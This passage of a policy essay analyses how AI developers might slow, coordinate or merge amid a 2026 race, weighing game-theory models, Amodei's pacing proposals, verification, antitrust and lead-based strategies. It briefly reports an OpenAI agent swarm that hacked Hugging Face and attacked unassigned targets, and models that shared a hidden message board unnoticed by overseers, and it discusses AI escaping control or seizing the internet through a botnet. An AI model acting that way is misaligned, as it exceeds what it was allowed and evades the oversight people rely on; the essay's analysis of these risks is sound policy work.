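In both models, greater shared danger makes firms more careful. In Gan's, each month of delay removes more hazard when there is more hazard to remove, so labs competing for the same prize slow down. In the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no such effect. But participants risked only their own few pounds, and a player who lost the race risked nothing. The experiment therefore can't test the models' reason for restraint, that a disaster would ruin everyone, but it does cast doubt on the idea that people adjust their caution smoothly as the danger rises.

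The sharpest conflict is about voluntary restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace without an agreement if the danger is moderate or high and each sees soon enough what the other is doing. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise on speed would not last, mostly because each lab chooses a single research share for the entire takeoff. A lab can therefore break its promise without its rival speeding up in response, which is the threat that sustains the safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

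Real companies can react, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's result. But that result covers only two firms, and at least three are now within weeks of each other. Companies also see little of each other's internal models. On these assumptions, a voluntary slowdown seems possible but fragile.

Participants in the experiment copied each other, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than Gan's. Copying can keep two careful players careful, because each knows that an unsafe move will probably bring another in reply, but it can also turn one early unsafe move into a run of them. Participants saw every move immediately and still chose unsafe ones more than half the time, so this visibility alone was not enough to prevent unsafe play.

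The models also differ on what happens when one company slows down first. According to the University of Chicago's account of work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing commitment to slow down should lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rival labs slow down only partly, and in a market with a smaller prize they would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the response depends on the rival's strategy. We can't yet tell from the events of 2026 which model is right, because no leading company has clearly slowed down.

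## Whether developers should agree to limit their speed

If companies agreed on a pace, none of them would have to guess how its rivals would respond to restraint. They could remain separate firms and still compete for customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, made the basic case for this kind of cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

### Why companies that want to be careful may cut corners

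Drug companies can earn a fortune by beating their rivals to market, but they don't usually skip trials to do it. Askell and colleagues think this is mainly because customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a model is, and its developers often can't either. The victims of an accident may never have used the product, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Regulators may not understand the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

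The result can be a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to do better by being careless. Some collective action problems benefit the public. In a price war, the sellers would all like to charge more but can't agree to do it, so customers pay less. But when companies race to cut precautions, the public loses too. Askell and colleagues therefore want companies to cooperate on safety while still competing in other ways.

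Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. The company gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is, and d if neither is. It does better by being careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

| Condition | In the formula | What might help |
|---|---|---|
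| Trust | p is high | Companies let outsiders see how much safety work they do |
| Large shared gains from care | a is high | Customers pay more for safe models |
| Small losses from being careful alone | b is not too low | A careful company that falls behind keeps its customers |
| Small gains from exploiting a careful rival | c is low | Regulators fine careless companies |
| Large shared losses from carelessness | d is low | Everyone expects an accident to bring harsh new rules |

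For example, suppose a company's payoff is 4 if both companies are careful (a), 0 if only it is careful (b), 5 if only its rival is careful (c) and 2 if neither is (d). Even a company that is certain its rival will be careful does better by being careless, so trust alone can't solve the problem. If a regulator fines careless companies 1.5, c falls to 3.5 and d to 0.5, and a company will be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If customers also reward a company that is careful alone, raising b to 0.25, it will be careful if it thinks that chance is greater than one in three.

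A company that shows it trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back. Repeated dealings also encourage cooperation, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But Askell and colleagues warn that cooperation is harder when the leading companies are closely matched, and when progress is so fast that there may be no second round. Both problems were worse in late 2026 than in 2019, though far more people in the industry now say they fear a shared disaster.

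The argument assumes that being first is valuable, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. A latecomer can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Companies that doubted the value of being first would have less reason to hurry, with or without an agreement.

### Amodei's plan

In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei still thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). In September his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had told it to attack. Amodei feared that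 within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He replied to people who had wanted a pause in 2023 that nobody could have made good use of one. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The case for pacing depends on this belief, because if researchers would learn little in the extra time, delay would only postpone the danger.

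Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, with outsiders confirming that they have. In the first step of his plan, evaluators would examine both the training process and the finished models, report incidents and check whether companies keep their promises. The later steps are common limits among companies in democracies and then an agreement with authoritarian governments, and both depend on those checks. He doesn't insist on taking the steps in order.

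The September essay gave no figure for the speed limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. Anthropic also adopted two measures on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh reports that Anthropic is also delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

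A wait of fixed length slows progress more as models take less time to build. If each generation takes 90 days to build, a 14-day wait per generation slows progress by 13%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days slows it by 40 to 50%. If AI later cuts the building time to 14 days, a 14-day wait halves the speed of progress. These slowdowns are upper limits, because human researchers and older models can keep working during the wait.

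In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is unimpressed by the voluntary version. He supposes that six more generations follow once AI starts improving itself rapidly. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to what Amodei says alignment researchers need. The voluntary version is therefore mostly a trial of the method.

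### Which objections apply to which agreements

Most objections to collaboration are objections to limits on speed. Companies can share safety findings without slowing down, although a shared finding may help a rival go faster.

| Objection | Shared safety findings | Common standards and audits | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival will not stop | Hardly matters | Matters if audits delay models | Matters most |
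| Nobody can check compliance | Small problem: the rival can test the finding | Auditors need to see internal models | Serious, especially between countries |
| It breaks competition law | Low risk if companies keep commercial plans out of it | Some risk if a standard keeps products off the market | High risk, unless a government imposes the limit |
| It protects incumbents | No, if everyone gets the findings | Yes, if small firms can't afford to comply | Yes, if it stops followers from catching up |
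| Computing power piles up | No | Hardly | Yes, above all in a complete pause |
| Delay costs lives and growth | No | A little | Yes |
| Promises give way | Companies may keep the best findings | Likely without penalties | Likely without penalties |

### A rival that keeps going

The most common objection is that if American companies slow down, China will overtake them. Anthropic has made a version of this argument. In a scenario for 2028, it describes Chinese companies using American computing power to catch up and even move ahead, after which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

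The essay *America First* observes that America needs an agreement with China only if China could otherwise overtake it. The main evidence on whether China could is the size of the American lead. Suppose American companies are five months ahead and both countries have been improving at the same speed. If the Americans stop, China draws level in five months. If they go at half speed, China takes ten months to draw level, but the Americans make five months' worth of progress in that time, so they again gain only five months. However large the slowdown, a country that slows down alone gains at most the length of its lead before its rival draws level.

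Five months is a reasonable middle figure for the American lead in the summer of 2026. That is long enough for about two of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants, but not for an extra year or two. The United States could gain more time if Chinese developers are slower without new American models to copy. The AI Futures Project's guess that China would need about a year to catch up is on the optimistic side.

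In the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that America has other ways to hold China back and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The main way is to control chip exports, which Amodei wants to keep doing while the United States seeks China's cooperation on safety. These aims conflict to some extent, since a country that can't buy the best chips has little reason to promise its rival that it will go slowly, and might see the agreement as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. But a country that is behind and afraid of an accident could still gain from a limit that binds the leader too.

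Other critics doubt that an agreement with China is out of reach. AI Impacts asks what prevents the heads of the leading AI companies, who say AI threatens humanity, from agreeing to pause and then approaching China's leader. The Toda Peace Institute objects to democracies writing the rules alone and wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big leap in capability. The UN process would be slow, but a coalition without China, the second-largest AI power, can't remove the competitive pressure its members feel most.

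None of this is much of an argument against sharing safety findings with China. A Chinese model that escapes its developer's control would endanger Americans too, so they benefit if the developer learns to prevent the escape.

### Checking that others have slowed down

In June 2026 Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped, according to Quartz. Dawn adds that the developers would need rules for when a pause begins and ends. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise of research on systems that could do the checking. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July said that the world still lacked such tools.

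A moderate limit can be harder to verify than a complete halt. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, so inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing a run that broke a halt. Some progress could continue even under a halt, because researchers can improve their methods with relatively little computing power. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much harder to check from outside. A company could break it by letting a few hundred researchers use a finished model, which outsiders would not see, so inspectors would have to work inside the company and read its records.

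A cap on the rate of progress also requires a good measure of progress. Reasonable analyses of METR's data put Anthropic's recent speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9 times. If an agreement had allowed Anthropic 1.5 times its old speed, the evaluators couldn't have said with confidence whether it was complying. Rules about actions, such as how long a company waits before using a model, are therefore easier to check than rules about capability.

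Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about the difference, because evaluators invited by a company can't punish it. But they could tell its rivals that it had broken its commitment, which may be enough to deter the company if those rivals would respond by speeding up.

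The 1972 biological weapons treaty is a warning for governments considering an agreement to limit the speed of AI development. The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a large scale. The treaty has no inspection system, and when neither side can check on the other, each can talk itself into breaking an agreement that the other is keeping.

### Competition law and the profits of the leaders

American competition law treats some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effect. It judges others by the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact to delay better AI models could look like an ordinary cartel, since customers would get worse products than they would under competition. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause.

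An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety collaboration by law, perhaps by copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It also suggests that, without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they would judge honest safety research by the rule of reason. This would help companies that want to share findings more than companies that want to hold back products. For the second group, the safest route is a limit that the government imposes, because a company that obeys the law hasn't made a deal with its competitors. A company that decides on its own to slow down doesn't need an exemption either.

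Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse", though they want safety talks to go ahead. Their suspicion is reasonable. AI companies spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and all of them could save money by agreeing to slow down, so they have a reason to do so apart from public safety.

The company that proposes the rules may also benefit most from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. When Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios (2026) predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

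Whether a rule does this depends on whom it slows. If every developer may improve by at most 15 points a year, the companies stay in the same order. If the rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does, it slows the leader and lets the others catch up. Audits can instead put smaller companies at a disadvantage, because their cost is largely fixed. An audit cost of $50 million a year would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's $81 billion revenue, but a tenth of the revenue of a company that makes $500 million.

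Some of Amodei's other positions don't fit the accusation well. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws than the federal government in most areas, and that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both. This is modest evidence that he is sincere, and the proposal could be good for the public even if Anthropic also profits from it. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, which is at least as much an argument for government limits as against limits.

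### Computing power saved up during a pause

During a pause in training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep having ideas. When the pause ends, a company could use all the chips and ideas it has saved up in one giant training run. People often call the stock of unused chips a compute overhang.

If the computing power available for a leading training run doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for a lab's total, a company that pauses for one year can go straight to a run four times as large as its last one. After two years, the run can be sixteen times as large. The resulting model is no more capable than the one the company would have had by then without a pause, but safety researchers have had no intermediate models to learn from. Amodei's case for extra time relies on studying capable models, so a big jump at the end could undo part of the benefit.

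The size of the jump depends on the kind of limit. Anthropic's six-week delay would make its next run only about 17% larger on these assumptions, which is too small to worry about. A one-year pause with a known end date is the worst case, because companies can keep buying chips knowing they will soon use them. A halt with no end date would make new chips less attractive, although customers would still want some to run existing models. A limit that lets models improve slowly causes no jump while everyone obeys, but unused capacity still builds up, and a company that breaks the agreement can use it immediately.

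An agreement could deal with the overhang by lifting its limits gradually. For instance, it might bar developers from more than doubling the size of their training runs between one round of safety tests and the next. Reaching a run sixteen times as large would then take four steps, with tests after each. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a short pause that ends all at once, but a much weaker one against steady pacing. No one has direct evidence of how such an agreement would work, because the leading developers have never paused together.

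### What delay costs

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about AI, slowing it down will mean that more people die, and this is the strongest moral argument for going faster.

By a rough calculation, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. This assumes that the postponed AI would have prevented a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, or 6 million. There are about 8.3 billion people in the world, so 6 million deaths are equal, in expected lives, to a 0.07% chance that everyone dies. If AI would have prevented every death, the threshold is 0.7 percentage points.

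This calculation counts only people alive today and treats every death alike. Someone who cares about future generations will accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk, while someone who expects AI to give people centuries of extra life will require a larger one. But the calculation still helps locate where people disagree. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it. That reduction of half a percentage point justifies a year's delay on the cautious view of AI's medical benefits, but not on the most optimistic one. If the risk is only 0.1%, a year's delay can hardly be worth it on either view.

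A slowdown also wouldn't postpone every benefit. Doctors and scientists could go on using existing models under Amodei's plan, and even under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. New drugs would still need trials in people, which take years however quickly AI finds the drug. The economic cost might come sooner. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI investment has become so important that any decision that hurts the leading companies' business would probably affect the whole American economy.

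### Promises under commercial pressure

Labs would have to keep a voluntary agreement despite the competition that made it necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view in the industry that a slowdown may soon be needed but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In February, Anthropic retreated from its promise to stop unilaterally, which fits that view. Karpf similarly argues that Amodei's worry in September led him to call for slower progress but not to delay selling shares in his company.

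Other industries have a mixed record of regulating themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and helps their operators share good practices, and experts generally consider it a success. Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, has a poorer reputation. The nuclear scheme has probably done better because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose real penalties. Two schemes aren't much evidence, but they suggest that voluntary standards work better when a regulator backs them.

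Amodei thinks that competition can also make companies more cautious. When Anthropic hires people who were attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This may work for measures that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to work for slowing down, because a company that slows down may lose far more than a few recruits. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic tries to lead the industry in safety by staying at the front of the race, which makes its rivals go faster too.

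Investors' reactions so far don't settle how strong the pressure is. AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown, but Parekh reports that Anthropic's rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its own waiting period. Investors may like a cautious company, or they may have noticed that 14 days is very short. Better evidence is that Anthropic accepts 14 days alone but would accept 60 to 90 days under a law. This suggests that a binding rule could get companies to wait about four to six times as long as they will by themselves.

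Some people in the industry still hope that voluntary restraint will spread. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies had shared safety standards. Amodei had already argued in a June essay for binding rules like those for aircraft, including mandatory technical testing of frontier models.

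### Faster, slower or stopped

People who want faster development are right that a country that slows down alone can't gain more time than its lead allows, and that a delay loses lives for no benefit if researchers learn nothing from it. They can also cite Amodei's view that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Their case is much weaker if the risk of catastrophe is several per cent and a year of safety research can noticeably reduce it. President Trump's reply to the September proposals, that America is ahead and should stay ahead, doesn't address that possibility.

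Those who want a halt think pacing is far too timid. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when the only sensible thing is to stop. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Slowing down does help a driver who can see the edge in time to brake, so the comparison depends on how far ahead developers can see. The Hugging Face incident supports Häggström here. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and people discovered this only after the hack.

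Amodei rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Martin thinks many people in the industry share a fatalistic belief that someone will eventually build whatever can be built. That is a reason to doubt that a halt would last forever, but a five-year halt could still be very useful. The more serious difficulty is political, because a halt needs the United States and China to agree on nearly everything that pacing requires and to give up much more.

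Voluntary pacing is the easiest of these policies to start but the least able to provide the year or two that Amodei wants. A legal limit in the United States could provide a few months before China caught up, and anything longer would require China's agreement or a wider American lead. Companies can start sharing safety findings and evaluators' reports now, and governments could develop the tools for a slowdown without obliging anyone to use them. If the danger turns out to be small, some money will have been wasted on inspectors, but if it is large and governments have waited, there may be no time left to develop a way to check what rivals are doing.

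## Whether projects should merge or one should pull far ahead

An agreement on speed leaves the rivals in place, and each still has to worry that another will cheat. Two other policies would remove the rivals, either by merging the leading projects or by putting one so far ahead that the others no longer mattered.

Sam Altman described both a merger and a single dominant company to OpenAI's staff in mid-October 2026, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He called the merger the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed about ten years ago that countries jointly run an AI laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. In the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first company whose AI can improve itself uses its new wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. "Obviously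 I think that one's terrible," Altman said, as quoted in The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He prefers an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would leave the companies separate.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 points out in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) that the two plans end in much the same way, with only one place in the world able to build the strongest AI. According to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to support and couldn't give ground to competitors in the meantime.

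### What a merger would change

Teams that merge have no reason to skip tests for fear of each other, but the 
safety gain depends on who stays out. In the 2013 race model, with capabilities public and enmity at its maximum, merging three of four teams cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 52%, and bringing in the last team cuts it to zero. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last merger, which in practice would be between American and Chinese developers and would be the hardest to arrange. The model probably understates the value of the earlier mergers because its merged team is no stronger than any other. A real merged project would have a longer lead over whoever stayed out.

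A merged project could also go faster. Three equal companies would together have three times the computing power of each. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it would need

6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 months

to grow that much alone. The new project could start a training run on its first day that none of its parents could have afforded until the following year. A merger takes away a reason to hurry and at the same time makes hurrying easier, so the result depends on what the managers want.

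Pooling safety staff is a more straightforward benefit of merging. Companies now repeat one another's safety work because they keep their internal models secret. In a merged project, all the safety researchers could study the same unreleased model. But companies can share many safety findings without merging, so a merger would mainly help with safety work that requires access to commercial secrets.

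People who dislike the idea often say that it creates a single point of failure. Whether this makes things worse depends on how much harm one bad system can do. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of building an AI that escapes its control. If one such AI is enough to destroy everyone, the risk with three independent projects is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

and a single project, at 10%, is much safer. But if well-behaved systems can contain a rogue one, disaster requires all three projects to fail, and the risk is

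0.1³ = 0.1%

which makes the single project a hundred times as dangerous. Real failures wouldn't be independent, because the companies use similar methods, so both comparisons exaggerate. Rendall and colleagues lean towards the more pessimistic assumption. They warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which actors disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one decides the outcome for everybody. Amodei's hope that well-built AI will defend people against badly built AI points the other way. Nobody has settled this, and it matters more to the case for merging than anything about staff or budgets.

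Merging all projects into one would probably weaken outside checks. Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues after disagreements about how to build AI safely, and they founded Anthropic the next year. Researchers who lost a similar argument inside a single worldwide project would have nowhere comparable to go. Regulators would also lose the evidence that competitors provide. When a company claims that a safeguard is impossible or too expensive, a competitor that already uses it can prove the company wrong.

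### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to do something close to merging. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI made this promise because it worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without enough time for safety precautions. The details would vary from case to case, but the charter's example of a trigger is that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

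Suppose OpenAI thinks a safety-conscious rival has a 60% chance of building such a system within two years and puts its own chance at 20%. Under its promise, OpenAI should then stop competing and help the rival. But if OpenAI puts its own chance at 60% too, the rival isn't clearly going to get there first, and OpenAI can reasonably say the promise doesn't apply. This was roughly the situation in November 2026, when OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, where it would do the most good. It also lets OpenAI judge whether its rival is safety-conscious, and OpenAI has a strong financial reason to decide that the rival isn't.

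The promise's legal status is unusual. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object but required the new company to adopt the charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from an advocacy coalition that had criticised the original plan, welcomes this but notes that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where the coalition says it would have to be to bind the company legally. The attorneys general could probably go to court if OpenAI dropped the charter altogether, but it is doubtful that they could force it to stand aside for a particular competitor.

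Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. Instead, OpenAI makes the milder statement that it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, which was still on its website after the new principles came out, so Desmarais goes a little too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Still, it would be unwise to count on the promise to step aside, given Altman's remark that the company can't give ground to competitors.

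An actual merger has come up once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to replace him and discussed combining the two companies, according to Reuters, as cited by 新智元. Amodei declined both offers, and Altman was back within days. A merger would be much harder now, because both companies were seeking valuations above $1 trillion by October 2026 and their investors would have to agree on how to divide the combined company.

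### One Western project or an international one

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. A single American or Western project would still have China as a rival, but it could use the American lead to pause and test its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can't each use that whole lead separately, because they are too close to one another. On 3 December 2026 the nearest Chinese developer, Moonshot, was 93 days behind Anthropic, while OpenAI and Google were at most 37 days behind. If Anthropic had stopped for two months of testing, another American company would have passed it well before Moonshot did.

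A law that slowed all three companies equally would achieve the same thing without putting them under one management, so anyone who favours a merger on these grounds has to explain why it would be better than a law. The best answer is probably that inspectors find it hard to check whether a company is obeying a limit on how fast it develops AI, whereas the head of a merged project could order the work to slow down.

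That authority is also the main objection. The head of the project, or the government behind it, would decide when to release the most powerful technology in the world, who could use it and when to stop. OpenAI's charter promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". In a blog post in April 2026, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was for nobody to have the ring. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States, which is a serious problem for people who want to win the race in order to protect democracy.

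China would probably respond too. Even if it isn't racing now, a US national project that openly aimed to reach AGI first could persuade it to start.

An international project that included China would avoid this. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the major governments could set up a joint project to absorb many existing efforts. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research institutes RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps calls a single AGI under United Nations control politically and technically implausible. She would rather have governments and companies build separate systems for simulating crises, with common rules for testing them. She argues this only briefly, but the Shenzhen talks support her view for now, because the two countries ended them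 without a written agreement even on keeping humans in military decisions. CERN is also a weak precedent. Its members share a machine that gives none of them power over the others, so their success in running it is little evidence that they could share control of superintelligence.

### Spending a six-month lead

If nobody will merge, one project might try to get far enough ahead that it has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely, partly so that it would have a healthy lead and could "cash in" some of it when safety required. The extra time would come at a useful point, since the leader would have the world's most capable AI to study and could put many copies of it to work on alignment.

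Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both projects move at the same speed. If the leader stops making its AI more capable and spends four months on safety, it will still be two months ahead when it resumes. In the 2013 model, too, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. The plan works under these assumptions, but a small change in them could make it fail.

| What happens | Who leads after the four months |
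|---|---|
| The rival really is six months behind | The leader, by two months |
| The rival was only three months behind | The rival, by one month |
| The rival steals the model on the first day and can build on it at once | The rival, by four months |
| The theft saves the rival three of its six months | The rival, by one month |
| The rival doubles its speed when the pause begins | The rival, by what used to be two months of progress |

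The leader could easily misjudge the gap. Suppose the gap between released models is six months, but the leader releases each model one month after finishing it and the rival waits four months. The true gap is 6 + 1 − 4 = 3 months. If the leader thinks gaps of three, six and nine months are equally likely, its average estimate is six, but a four-month pause has a one-in-three chance of putting it behind. A leader that insists on staying ahead can safely pause only for the low end of its estimate. It also has to estimate the forward-looking gap, which published figures seldom include.

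Stealing a model means copying its weights. A thief would still lack the leader's computing power and much of its staff's know-how, so a theft would probably save the rival only some of the six months. A rival that steals the model on the first day of the leader's pause gets it without any of the safety work, and then has four months to build on it while the leader stands still. A pause also makes theft easier, because the best model in the world stays in the same place for months. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

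An alert leader could limit the damage by ending its pause when it discovered a theft or a faster rival. But the amount of safety work it did would then depend on what the thieves did. The leader would need good security and good intelligence about its rivals before it paused, because it couldn't develop either quickly.

Most of the gaps in late 2026 are too short to allow four months of safety work. A company that is 37 days ahead can't take that long without losing its lead, and even the 93 days between Anthropic and Moonshot would not have been enough. Anyone who wants to use a lead this way must first build a bigger one, and building it may use up the time it was supposed to provide. If a company has to cut a year of safety work to get six months ahead, it gains nothing by then spending four months on safety.

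### Whether speed or uncertainty causes wars

A rival that can't catch up or steal the model might attack. States have sometimes started preventive wars because they expected an enemy to become much stronger. The four-month pause is dangerous because the leader has a system that frightens its rival but hasn't yet used it to protect itself.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival to stop its AI research. Most politicians still think of superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking another nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible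 cause of war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues also fear that a race would lead governments to automate more of their decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

A race could thus bring war, loss of control and concentrated power. Rendall and colleagues treat concentrated power as a further problem, separate from their three main dangers. They draw some of this from Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's work on the "Manhattan trap", the idea that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A country could face all these risks in the same race, but a single superintelligence could not both escape human control and serve a dictator. Alignment research therefore involves an awkward trade-off, because making a system more obedient also makes it a better tool for whoever owns it.

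Kreps thinks a long period before AGI in which states don't know what their rivals can do is more dangerous than AGI itself or developing it quickly. States that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst and arm in response, which alarms the rival in turn, a pattern scholars call the security dilemma. Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a quick and visible advance to AGI would shorten the dangerous period, and AGI could then help leaders predict how others would react to a blockade or a threat.

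The American missile scare of the late 1950s supports her point about uncertainty, but better information would have helped the Americans whether they moved fast or slowly. Her argument for going fast assumes moderate openness, meaning that rivals can at least see test results and roughly how much computing power each project uses. She admits that a state might gain by hiding its progress. Anthropic's cuts to METR's published assessment are a discouraging sign for openness.

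In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, argues that speed itself is the danger. Competition is already leading companies to cut corners, and he expects the consequences to get worse as governments adopt AI for national security. He also warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. He wants strict safety and security standards, with checks that they are followed around the world.

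The two disagree partly because they expect different timetables. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Reaching AGI in ten years instead of twenty would remove a decade of uncertainty, but reaching it in one year instead of two would remove only a year and might halve the time left for safety research. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore weakens the case for hurrying, even for someone who accepts Kreps's argument about uncertainty. Her chapter also discusses AI that makes mistakes, but not AI that pursues its own goals.

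### What the winner does next

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, grants in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that America might well reach AGI a year or two before China, but asks what would happen then. China would see that AGI is possible, declare an emergency and start racing in earnest, with the American example to copy or steal. America would have about a year to do something with millions of AGIs.

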